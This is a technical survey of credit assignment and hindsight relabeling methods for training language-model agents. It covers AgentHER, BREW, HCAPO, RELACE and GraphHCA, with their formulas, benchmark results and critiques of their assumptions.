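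Suppose the decision that earns +1 also moves the market down by 3. Its true value is −2, which is worse than the other decision's −1. Subtracting the whole market swing removes this loss along with the noise, so the worse decision still appears to earn +1, and more data will not correct the error. If an action has its entire effect through the market, the agent can learn nothing about it after the subtraction. Mesnard and colleagues call this "learned helplessness", because the agent attributes everything to chance. The sales agent could safely use national demand over the six months as a baseline, but not the customer's later enthusiasm, which the proposal may have caused.

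Few tasks specify which information is safe to use in the baseline, so CCA learns what to use. One network takes the entire run as input and outputs $\Phi_t$, which is trained to predict the return. A classifier predicts the action from $\Phi_t$, and training penalizes $\Phi_t$ for any information that makes this prediction better than the policy's own probabilities. CCA therefore still needs a hindsight classifier, but uses it to check the baseline.

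In a one-step test, noise made the ordinary policy gradient perform much worse but hardly affected CCA. With almost no noise, CCA did worse than usual because some information about the action leaked into $\Phi_t$. Weakening the penalty made the results much worse. In a key-and-door task where each apple was worth either 1 or 10 for the whole run, an ordinary actor-critic needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. CCA learned the task quickly and beat both forms of HCA.

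### How much of a return is luck?

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, write the return of a run as an exact sum. They treat the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player, nature, and give nature its own advantage:

$$B(s,a,s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

This is how much better the next state is than the average next state after the same action. The return of any run is then

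$$Z_0 = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \big( A(s_t,a_t) + \gamma B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \big),$$

the average return plus the agent's advantages (skill) and nature's advantages (luck). A lottery winner has an advantage of zero for picking the numbers and a huge $B$ for the draw.

For the sales agent, without discounting and with a signed contract treated as a state worth 1:

| Proposal and result | Average | Skill | Luck | Return |
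|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, signed | 0.02 | +0.01 | +0.97 | 1 |
| Tailored, not signed | 0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Standard, signed | 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.99 | 1 |
| Standard, not signed | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The variance of skill is 0.0001 and that of the return is 0.0196, so the choice of proposal accounts for about half a percent of the variance in results. Subtracting the luck would remove the rest. But to know that 0.97 of a contract was luck, the agent must already know that tailored proposals succeed 3% of the time, which is what it is trying to find out. Separating skill from luck helps mainly when the agent can learn about luck from other data, such as the many other steps and runs with similar chance events.

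Pan and Schölkopf estimate all three parts together by fitting them to recorded runs. They constrain skill to average zero over the policy's actions and luck to average zero over the possible next states. The runs can come from any policy, and the method does not require that policy's action probabilities. It does require a model of the possible next states, so they train another network to provide one.

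*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tested whether older methods can separate skill from luck. In its 100-step task, the first action leads either to a branch where the final action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. The paper compared its own method with ten earlier ones, including COCOA, CCA, H-DICE and both forms of HCA. Without added noise, several earlier methods matched or beat the new one, but HCA failed because both branches end in the same observation. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, all the earlier methods got worse and the new one performed best.

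Li and colleagues' method replays each run with some actions changed. It reuses the recorded chance events wherever the state and action are unchanged, so their noise cancels when the runs are compared, and it draws new events elsewhere. This at least doubles the number of steps per run and needs a simulator that can continue from any state, which rules out cases such as six months of interaction with a real customer.

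### What carried over to language models

All of these experiments trained small networks on games and simulations, and the original algorithms are mostly of historical interest for large language models. Because a language model's context contains its earlier actions, the proof by Meulemans and colleagues applies, and state-conditional HCA reduces to REINFORCE however good the classifier is. Their own estimator also sums over every possible action, which is practical for a few moves in a game but not for every reply a model might write, so they suggest sampling actions instead.

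Later work still uses the rule about baselines. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains two language models together, a thinker that produces reasoning and a solver that gives the answer. The thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the reward the solver gets alone. This baseline meets the independence condition of Mesnard and colleagues because the solver's solo attempt does not depend on what the thinker wrote in that run.

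Some methods still use learned models of the outcome, often in a narrow role. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much context to keep for each of its tools. A small network predicts the later cost of those decisions, then predicts it again as if the agent had kept one tool's context in full. The difference counts against the decision to cut that tool's context. Because the prediction may be wrong, the method also spreads part of the penalty for failures evenly over the active tools, which requires no model. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) replaces the learned model with counts of how often events occur, which gives an exact test but limits the method to tasks small enough for counting.

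Other methods use a language model to judge what mattered. Zhang describes C3, a method from March 2026 that replaces a single turn with a default action and has a language model estimate how the run would have ended. The turn's credit is the actual reward minus this estimate. Usually no one reruns the task to check the estimate, so the credit depends on the model's judgment, and changing the default action or the model changes the quantity being measured. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome is not enough for a model to separate luck from cause.

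## How are the failed runs of language-model agents relabeled?

Hindsight experience replay can take the achieved goal, such as the position of a box, directly from the state. A language-model agent's goal is a sentence, and no formula turns a finished run into a sentence describing what the agent achieved.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find copper wire for less than $5 a kilogram. It searches seven suppliers and returns an offer at $5.30. The run failed, but it would be a good response to a request to compare the seven suppliers' prices. Reusing it takes three steps, usually all done by another language model: working out what the agent achieved, writing a request that the run satisfies, and checking that it does.

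Using a language model to relabel failed runs makes sense only if describing a finished run is easier than doing the task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, found good evidence of this in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Llama-3.3-70B completed 34% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. But when it named the goals a smaller agent had achieved, 180 of the 200 labels the researchers checked were correct.

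### AgentHER's four stages

AgentHER works on recorded failures and never runs the agent again.

1. **Failure detection.** The first stage sorts each failure into one of six types, such as an incomplete result, a violated condition or a tool error. It also decides whether the run contains anything worth saving and assigns a weight between 0 and 1. Runs with a weight below 0.3 drop out, for example because the agent made up what it observed.
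2. **Outcome extraction.** A model lists what the agent achieved and the facts it found, using only what appears in the recorded observations.
3. **Relabeling.** GPT-4o mini turns this list into a new request. The request has to sound natural, match the original in complexity without referring to it, and contain no claim that the run doesn't support. The model also rates its own confidence. If the rating is at least 0.5, a second model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the request with the full run and has to approve it as well. The pipeline tries up to three times.
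4. **Packaging.** A program converts the new request and the old run into training examples.

If none of the attempts passes both checks, the published algorithm can fall back on a request that the first model rated between 0.4 and 0.5, without the second model's approval. A request with a lower rating can therefore face a weaker test than one with a higher rating.

The training examples come in two forms. In the first, the model simply learns to produce the run in response to the new request. The second uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally trains a model to prefer one answer over another for the same prompt. Ding keeps the run $\tau$ fixed and compares two prompts, the new request $\hat g$ and the original $g$. The loss is

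$$-w \log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau|\hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau|\hat g)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\tau|g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau|g)}\Big),$$

where $w$ is the weight from the first stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the run becomes more likely after the new request and less likely after the original one.

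The usual derivation of DPO doesn't cover this case because the two answers have different prompts, so a term that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. The formula may still be a useful heuristic, but it has the same weakness as other penalties on whole runs. In the copper wire example, it makes the search of the seven suppliers less likely after the original request, even though searching was right.

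### What AgentHER gained

Ding's main experiment used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab. A GPT-3.5 agent supplied 3,000 failed runs, alongside 500 successful ones. AgentHER accepted 2,144 of the failures, or 71.5%. For the test, Ding held back 200 tasks that did not appear in the training data. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs:

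| Method | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.2 |
| Successes only | 17.8 |
| The same failures with their original requests | 13.9 |
| Preference training, successes over failures (ETO) | 21.0 |
| Memory of past workflows (AWM) | 22.4 |
| AgentHER with one judge | 25.7 |
| AgentHER with two judges | 26.5 |

The gain over training on successes only is 8.7 percentage points, or about 17 more tasks out of 200. In the third row, which controls for the amount of data, adding failures with their original requests gave worse results than leaving them out. On ToolBench, where agents call software tools, AgentHER raised the success rate from 61.2% to 72.6%. A model trained only on WebArena also did better on ToolBench if its training data included relabeled runs (66.6% against 57.1%), so it had learned more than the layout of particular websites.

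Some of the gain doesn't depend on accurate labels. A model trained only on successes completed 18.9% of all 812 tasks, and one trained with full AgentHER completed 27.8%. When Ding attached random requests to the failed runs, the model completed 21.8%, so it kept about a third of the gain. Removing the confidence threshold from full AgentHER lowered the result to 23.7% and raised the share of wrong labels to 14.8%. Leaving out only the preference pairs lowered the result by 2.4 points.

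To measure label quality, Ding had three doctoral students check whether each of 200 relabeled runs per benchmark correctly and completely demonstrated its new request. The students did not see the original request or the confidence ratings. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that passed this check, was 97.1% with two judges and 94.1% with one.

Relabeling all 3,000 runs took 26 minutes and cost about 3 dollars in model calls. Ding reports that the training that followed cost 4.20 dollars, but the listed figures (4.4 hours on eight processors at 1.05 dollars an hour each) come to about 37 dollars.

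These success rates are low by the standards of late 2026. Ding already cites specialized agents that complete 50–65% of WebArena tasks, and current models are far stronger than Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment therefore shows how much relabeling helps a weak agent. A better agent provides less usable data for relabeling, because it fails less often and its failures are harder to reuse. When Ding collected new failures from the trained model and repeated the procedure, the second round added 1.6 points and the third added 0.5, and AgentHER accepted a smaller share of the failures each time.

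### Describing the whole path

A new request can also describe an agent's entire route. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) train agents to follow written directions through simulated buildings. During training, the agent explores while an expert program supplies the right action at every step. After a wrong turn, the original directions no longer match what the agent sees.

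Φ-Nav gives the images from a run to a vision-language model, which writes directions for the path the agent actually took. The model also gets one route with human-written directions as an example of the style. The agent then learns to imitate its own actions, given the new directions. If the agent took a detour and the label named only the destination, the agent would learn to take that detour whenever it was sent there. Directions for the whole path include the detour, so all of the agent's actions match them.

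Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't there. Φ-Nav therefore weights each relabeled run by a score $\lambda$ for how well the directions match the images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for following the expert, and the second is the loss for imitating the relabeled run. The score is the average of two comparisons, one between the whole route and the whole text, and one between each landmark and the individual images. Both use CLIP, a model that measures how closely a picture matches a text. A route past a large mirror to a kitchen counter scored 0.53, while a route without distinctive landmarks scored 0.22.

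Φ-Nav raised the success rate of an existing navigation system from 57.2% to 62.6% in buildings the agent had not seen in training. On a second benchmark, whose directions are almost four times as long, the gain was only about one point. Kim and colleagues think this is because long, detailed directions are harder to generate accurately.

With a fixed weight, the success rate was 59.1% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 58.6% at $\lambda = 1$. Kim and colleagues conclude that adapting the weight to each run helps. But their scores for generated directions average about 0.3, and they did not report results for a fixed weight near 0.3, so some of the improvement may come from a better average weight. Human-written directions average about 0.5 on the same measure, which suggests that the generated ones still contain many errors or are at least vaguer.

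### Rewriting runs for an agent's memory

AgentHER and Φ-Nav change the request but keep the actions, then train the agent's network. ECHO, the system in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025), changes both the request and the actions, without any training. It prompts the language model to list other goals it could have reached, given what it saw during a run. For each goal, the model writes a note with a short set of steps, which the agent can read on later tasks. If two notes concern the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

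In one run, the agent tried to pick up a grey key and failed, but it passed a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote directions to the star. Ordinary relabeling could not have done this, because the agent never reached the star. But nobody knows whether the new directions work until an agent tries them. Hu and colleagues tested 40 sets of directions in a grid world, and the agent reached the goal 34 times. In four of the six failures, the agent didn't follow the directions, and in the other two, the directions were impossible to follow.

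The grid world had four objects spread over four rooms, and the agent received 16 requests in a row, each to fetch one of them. Everything stayed in the same place between requests, so directions from one attempt were useful in the next. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than the same agent's without memory, and 42% higher than the next best method's.

Hu and colleagues also simulated organizations in which the agent had to find out who knew what. In these simulations, ECHO needed 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory, but it was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes general comments on its own mistakes. Rewritten runs seem to help most when the agent has to find the same things repeatedly.

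*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the agent's weights unchanged. BREW builds a knowledge base of short how-to documents from about 20 to 30 training tasks per benchmark. A model reads each run and its result and writes down lessons. A search procedure then tests different versions of the documents and keeps the best. For a failed run, a model also writes a new task that would suit what the agent did. BREW then runs the agent on that task and grades the new attempt, instead of assuming that the old run succeeded at it.

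This relabeling turns about half of the failures into successes. Kirtania and colleagues argue that this changes what the agent can learn, because a failed run yields warnings about what doesn't work, while a successful run with much the same behavior yields instructions on what to do. The table shows success rates in percent. OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and τ²-Bench tests customer service with software tools.

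| Benchmark | No memory | BREW without relabeling | BREW with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, agent with o3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld, agent with GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

Relabeling accounts for roughly half of BREW's gain and adds about 40% to the number of model calls needed to build the knowledge base. A difference of a few points on a few hundred test tasks could be due to chance, and on OSWorld the entire difference comes from about ten relabeled failures. But relabeling also improved results on every benchmark with each of the two simpler search procedures that Kirtania and colleagues tried.

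### A run can satisfy a request and still be a bad example

AgentHER's judges and human raters check whether a run satisfies its new request, but a run can pass that check and still not be worth imitating, as one of Ding's examples shows. A user asked which open issues on a GitLab project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for those updated in the last 30 days, and got 8. It then reported that there were no stale issues, although the other three were apparently the ones the user wanted.

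AgentHER recorded this as a minor failure in which nothing matched the user's condition. It changed the request to one for all open issues, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the pair because the agent had retrieved all 11 open issues at one point. But the run ends with a summary of only 8, so a model that imitates it learns to leave out 3 of the issues it was asked to list.

AgentHER also accepted some runs in which the agent repeated a single action at least three times before the end. There were 363 such runs among the 3,000 failed WebArena runs, and it accepted 21.5% of them, or about 78. These accepted runs produced an average gain of 3.4 points, compared with 9.5 for other runs.

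The best evidence on how much bad actions matter comes from Li and colleagues. Their method, hindsight supervised learning (HSL), asks the relabeling model to mark which actions contributed to the new goal. Training then skips the loss on all the others, so the agent sees them as part of the history but doesn't learn to repeat them. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for a small agent with one billion parameters and 800 correct demonstrations:

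| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| With relabeled runs, all actions imitated | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| With relabeled runs, irrelevant actions skipped | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Without this filter, relabeling barely improved the agent's performance. Li and colleagues explain that a weak agent often walks back and forth between the same places, which helps with neither the old goal nor the new one. With the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations, the filter mattered less but still added about 7 points.

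A run may satisfy its new request by luck, in which case the agent may not be able to repeat it, with the consequences described earlier for relabeling in general. A second judge or a human rater can't detect this from a single run, so the agent has to be run again. BREW's results suggest that the problem is common. A model wrote the new tasks to suit what the agent had just done, yet the agent failed about half of them on the second attempt, though some of those failures may come from badly written tasks. The 97% precision of AgentHER's labels doesn't measure how many of its runs an agent could repeat.

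Repeating every run would remove much of AgentHER's cost advantage. On OSWorld, BREW took about 5 minutes to summarize ten failures and write new tasks for them, and another 25 minutes to run the agent on those tasks.

### Do the new requests get easier?

The simplest way to make a failed run fit a request is to drop the condition it failed to meet. In another of Ding's examples, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that serves vegan food and is open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. The new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant in the city with a vegan menu. It omits the star and the late opening hours, which made the original task hard. The GitLab request lost its 30-day condition in the same way, despite AgentHER's instruction to match the original request's complexity.

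Ding's evidence against such a drift is that the relabeled requests are more varied than the original successes. They cover 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes, and are spread more evenly over the types. One of the new types is retrieval that depends on a condition. However, there are more than four times as many relabeled requests as original successes, which makes it easier to cover more types, and a varied set can still consist mostly of easy requests.

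Li and colleagues found that relabeling skewed the data toward easy goals. In ALFWorld, putting one object somewhere is part of the task of putting two objects there, so an agent that attempts the harder task often completes the easier one. The original data contained both tasks about equally often, but the relabeled data contained twice as many examples of the easier one. Tasks that required examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent rarely completed them by accident. After training with 800 demonstrations, the agent always succeeded at putting one object somewhere but completed only about 55% of the examining tasks.

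HSL tries to correct for this by sampling some relabeled runs more often than others. A run with $T$ actions, of which $n$ contributed to the goal, gets the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n.$$

The fraction favors runs without wasted actions, and the second factor favors goals that take more work. Of two ten-action runs, one with eight useful actions gets a weight of 6.7 and one with three gets 1.1. With 1,600 demonstrations, weighting raised success in new rooms from 88.1% to 96.3% but made little difference in familiar ones. It did not solve the problem with examining objects, because weighting can't create examples of goals the agent never reaches.

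### What happens to the user's original aim

Relabeled data contain no information about how to complete the tasks the agent failed, so all of these methods keep some training on the original tasks. HSL gives relabeled runs 30% of the weight in its loss and correct demonstrations 70%. Φ-Nav still learns from the expert's corrections, BREW keeps the warnings from failed runs, and AgentHER adds its relabeled runs to the 500 successes.

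Relabeling can also make an agent worse. When Li and colleagues relabeled only failed runs, and only with the last goal achieved, relabeling helped if the agent had few demonstrations. With the full set, the agent completed 70.2% of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 78.4% without relabeled data. They suggest that a better agent produces fewer failures to relabel, but that would explain a smaller benefit, not a loss. When they relabeled with every goal the agent achieved, including those in successful runs, it completed 97.8%.

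AgentHER also relabels only failures, and the relabeled failures improved its results. The two results are hard to compare because the agent in Ding's experiment started much weaker relative to its tasks, and AgentHER filters its labels more strictly. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns more directly to the original aim. It applies relabeling to a robot's failures on one task the robot cannot yet solve, so that progress on easier tasks can carry over to that one.

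Language makes relabeling possible for the sales agent, for which it was nearly useless before. A run that ends without a signed contract can be relabeled as a success at the request "Write this customer a tailored proposal", though not as a success at selling. Nearly all of the 98 failures in every 100 proposals would then be usable, and the agent might get better at writing both types of proposal. It would not learn that customers sign three times as often after a tailored one, because a well-written proposal satisfies the new request whether or not the customer signs. AgentHER's preference pairs would retain a little of this difference, since they still treat these runs as failures at the original request. But 99 of every 100 standard proposals and 97 of every 100 tailored ones fail, so the pairs would discourage both types almost equally.

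## How is hindsight credit computed for language-model agents?

Hindsight credit assignment keeps the task unchanged and needs each action's probability given the outcome. In the earlier experiments, a separate classifier had to learn this probability. With a language model, a program can instead add the outcome to the prompt and measure the recorded action's new probability.

Of three methods from 2026, HCAPO and RELACE take this shortcut, while GraphHCA gets the ratio by counting what happened in a group of runs. All three train small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on ALFWorld (the text game of household chores) and WebShop. WebShop is a simulated store with more than 1.1 million products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a request. The agent attempts each task eight times per update and gets its reward at the end of each run. HCAPO and RELACE limit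 runs to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and the environment scores each run as soon as it ends. The same model that took the actions therefore rescores them about a minute later.

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often GRPO credits steps wrongly by giving every step in a run the same score. Early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed runs brought the agent closer to its goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

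### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Two methods without hindsight serve as the main comparisons. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), from 2025, collects all the steps that started from the same state, in any of the eight runs, and compares what followed:

$$A^S(s_t,a_t) = \frac{\gamma^{T-t}R - \text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

where $T$ is the length of the run, $R$ is its final reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the steps from that state. GiGPO adds this to the GRPO score. A click on the right product page now competes with other clicks on that page, instead of with the average result from the start of the task. But its score still depends on how the rest of that run went.

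GraphGPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, removes this dependence. It merges the runs into a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each recorded action, and finds the shortest distance $d(s)$ from each state to success, along a path that can combine steps from different runs. An action that leads to state $s'$ then earns a reward proportional to $\omega^{d(s')+1}$, with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. An action in a failed run therefore gets credit if another run reached success from the state it led to.

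### HCAPO: putting the outcome in the prompt

HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, adds the final state of a successful run to the prompt and has the model score the action it took. The model generates nothing new. For an action made of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$p^H_t = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_j \,|\, y_{<j},\, s_t,\, s_{\text{final}})\Big).$$

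Dividing by $n$ keeps long actions from scoring low just because they are long. The 5 is a temperature, and because it is above 1, it flattens the scores. It turns an average token probability of 0.3 into 0.79, and 0.9 into 0.98. Tan and colleagues, however, describe it as sharpening the scores.

The theory would now divide by the action's probability without the outcome. HCAPO divides by the average score of all the actions in the run, and limits the result to a narrow range:

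$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{p^H_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k p^H_k},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\Big).$$

It multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio and adds the result, standardized over the group, to the GRPO score:

$$\hat A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}.$$

In a successful run, HCAPO sets the second term to zero if it is negative for an action, so hindsight can add credit to the action but not remove it. In a failed run, $R$ is 0, so the ratio has no effect, and the fifth of steps that Cheng and colleagues found useful in such runs get no credit from hindsight.

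Tan and colleagues justify the denominator by noting, correctly, that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes. But that average is for one action in one state, whereas HCAPO averages over different actions in different states, all with the same outcome. Using HCAPO's average in place of the ordinary probability can reverse the ranking of two actions, as the next example shows.

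In a WebShop run that Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use as an illustration, the request is for a heather grey shirt in a youth medium. The agent searches, opens one of 50 results, selects the options and buys the shirt. Almost any competent agent would click "heather grey", because the request names the color. Opening that particular product was a less obvious choice. The scores in the first two rows below are invented, and for simplicity the run contains only these two actions:

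| | Click "heather grey" | Open the product |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the outcome | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score with the outcome | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ratio of the two | 1 | 3 |
| HCAPO's weight | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| RELACE's weight | 0.8 | 1.2 |

HCAPO favors the click on the color because it was likely all along. 

The limits on the ratio also keep its influence small, since the most favored action gets at most 1.5 times the weight of the least favored one. HCAPO's discount of 0.95 per step creates the same difference between two actions eight steps apart.

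In another departure from the theory, Tan and colleagues found that the model easily recognized the action that finished a chore but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a container. A true hindsight ratio would be high for a step that success depends on and that the agent often fails to take. Their optional remedy averages each action's weighted return with that of the next action. On ALFWorld, this raised the 7B model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% but made almost no difference for the 1.5B model (87.0% and 87.2%).

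HCAPO also shortened the agent's WebShop runs to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the hindsight scores, which are supposed to expose redundant actions. The discount may explain part of the reduction, because it rewards shorter runs and GRPO's score doesn't include it.

### RELACE: dividing by the original score

RELACE scores each action twice, with and without the outcome, and uses the same length-adjusted score with a temperature of 1. It divides one score by the other before comparing with the rest of the run:

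$$u_t = \frac{p^H_t}{p_t}, \qquad \rho_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{u_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k u_k},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\Big).$$

In the shirt example, this ranks the actions correctly but loses the size of the difference between them. It also loses the meaning of a ratio of 1, which is that the outcome carries no information about the action. The color click has a raw ratio of 1, but it ends up with a weight of 0.8 because the other action in the run scored higher.

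The weighted returns then replace the plain returns in a comparison like GiGPO's. Two observations count as the same state if their text is at least 95% similar. RELACE also adopts HCAPO's averaging over neighboring steps and protection for successful runs.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested parts of the method on WebShop with the 1.5B model:

| Version | Return of the action | Average it is compared with | Success rate |
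|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Plain | Plain | 73.83% |
| Hindsight score only | Weighted by $p^H$ | Weighted by $p^H$ | 75.78% |
| Ratio on the action only | Weighted by $\rho$ | Plain | 60.94% (peak) |
| RELACE | Weighted by $\rho$ | Weighted by $\rho$ | 79.43% |

Dividing by the original score appears to add 3.65 points, which supports including the correction that HCAPO leaves out. The comparison with GiGPO is harder to interpret because GiGPO's 73.83% comes from Cheng and colleagues, and GiGPO uses a discount of 0.95 where RELACE uses 0.6. At 0.6, one extra step of delay changes a return by a factor of 1.67, more than the largest difference the hindsight weights can make.

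In the 2019 formulas, the advantage is the average weighted return minus the average plain return. The version in the third row resembles this most closely, and it did worst by far. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say this is because it compares quantities on different scales. The result still suggests that RELACE doesn't succeed by closely approximating the theoretical advantage.

### Is a prompted score a hindsight probability?

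A hindsight probability measures how likely the agent was to have taken an action, among runs that ended the same way. Prompting the model measures something different. In RELACE, the prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the final page or observation, and the score measures how likely the model would be to take the action given that goal. The two can agree if the model can predict which actions work in the environment, but the training does not ensure that they do.

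Exact hindsight probabilities, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the policy's own probability of taking the action. The sales agent sends a tailored proposal 50% of the time. The probability that it sent one is 75% given a contract and about 49.5% given none, and the weighted average of these is 50%. A model that assigns tailoring a large effect might estimate 75% after a contract and 25% after a failure. Those estimates average to 26%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Neither HCAPO nor RELACE requires its estimates to average to the policy's probability.

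RELACE's training records show that its scores can be far from real probabilities. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, actions scored 0.92 on average without the outcome and 0.28 with it. Exact probabilities would not fall like this, because in runs that reached a given outcome, the average log-probability of the actions taken must be at least as high given that outcome as without it. The most likely explanation is that the hindsight prompt is unfamiliar to the model, a problem that Tan and colleagues acknowledge for HCAPO. Dividing by the run's average removes the part of the drop that all its actions share. The gap also narrowed during training, and the average score with the outcome reached 0.79 by the end.

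Exact ratios would not fully solve the problem either. The 2019 theorem averages the weighted return over every run through the state, whichever action the agent took. HCAPO and RELACE weight only the return of the run that took the action, which counts the evidence twice. For the sales agent, tailored proposals would average $1.5 \times 0.03 = 0.045$ and standard ones $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, when their true values are 0.03 and 0.01. The better action would still rank first, but its estimated value would be nine times the other's instead of three times.

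Chakrabarti and Indurthi call their scores "practical credit proxies" and say that the exact formula does not make their estimator unbiased. The same description fits HCAPO's scores.

### GraphHCA: counting instead of prompting

*GraphHCA* uses the other side of Bayes' rule, the probability of success after an action divided by the probability before it. In a deterministic environment the action leads to exactly one next state $s'$, so

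$$\frac{h(a|s,\text{success})}{\pi(a|s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)},$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the agent's probability of eventually succeeding from state $s$. If it succeeds 20% of the time from the hallway and 60% of the time from the kitchen, walking to the kitchen has a ratio of $0.6/0.2 = 3$. No one has to rescore the action.

The method estimates $\Phi$ from the group of runs:

1. Merge identical states from all runs into one graph, and count how often the agent took each action in each state.
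2. Give successful end states a value of 1 and failed ones a value of 0. Set every other state to 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, and repeat until the numbers settle. They always do, even if the graph contains loops.
3. Give each action the credit $\log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$, the logarithm of the ratio. Values of $\Phi$ below 0.01 count as 0.01, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.
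4. Standardize the credits of all actions taken from the same state and add them to the GRPO score. A state that the agent visited only once gets no step-level credit.

When the reward is 1 or 0, $\Phi$ is the value function, so GraphHCA turns the hindsight ratio into a comparison of state values and doesn't need to train a second network. Within one state, $\log \Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions depends only on the value of the next state.

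GraphGPO also ranks actions by the next state, but it scores that state by its best recorded continuation. Suppose two states are both two steps from the goal, but the agent usually succeeds from the first and usually fails from the second. GraphGPO rates them equally, while GraphHCA rates the first higher. This difference seems to matter, because replacing the average in step 2 with the maximum lowered the 1.5B model's success on ALFWorld from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%.

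The formula no longer holds when the same action can lead to different states. Suppose the agent is in a state worth 0.3 and takes an action that leads to a state worth 0.6 half the time and to certain failure the other half. The action succeeds 30% of the time, exactly as often as the agent does from that state on average. Its true ratio is 1, and its credit should be $\log 1 = 0$. GraphHCA would instead give it an average credit of

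$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.01}{0.3} = 0.5 \times 0.69 - 0.5 \times 3.40 \approx -1.35.$$

The logarithm causes this error, since the plain ratios of 2 and 0 average to 1. An action that always led to a state worth 0.08 would get more credit than this gamble, even though that action would succeed about a quarter as often. Lowering the floor makes GraphHCA's error worse, and at 0.0001 the average credit is about −3.7. Hindsight experience replay has the opposite error and overvalues a lucky jump.

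The published tests were very unlikely to reveal this, because the same action in ALFWorld or WebShop normally has the same effect. GraphHCA also did best on Sokoban, a puzzle with equally predictable moves in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It solved 84.0% of the puzzles, compared with 81.6% for GraphGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

The derivation also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current state. A step limit violates this, since an agent that reaches the kitchen on step 45 of 50 has less time left than one that gets there on step 5. The graph treats both visits as the same.

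### The benchmark results

The table lists success rates in percent from the papers that introduced the three hindsight methods. Each baseline appears once for every paper that reports it.

| Method | Reported in the paper on | ALFWorld 1.5B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 1.5B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | HCAPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | RELACE | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
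| GRPO | GraphHCA | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | HCAPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO | RELACE | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| GiGPO | GraphHCA | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphGPO | RELACE | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| GraphGPO | GraphHCA | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | all three | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| RELACE | RELACE | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
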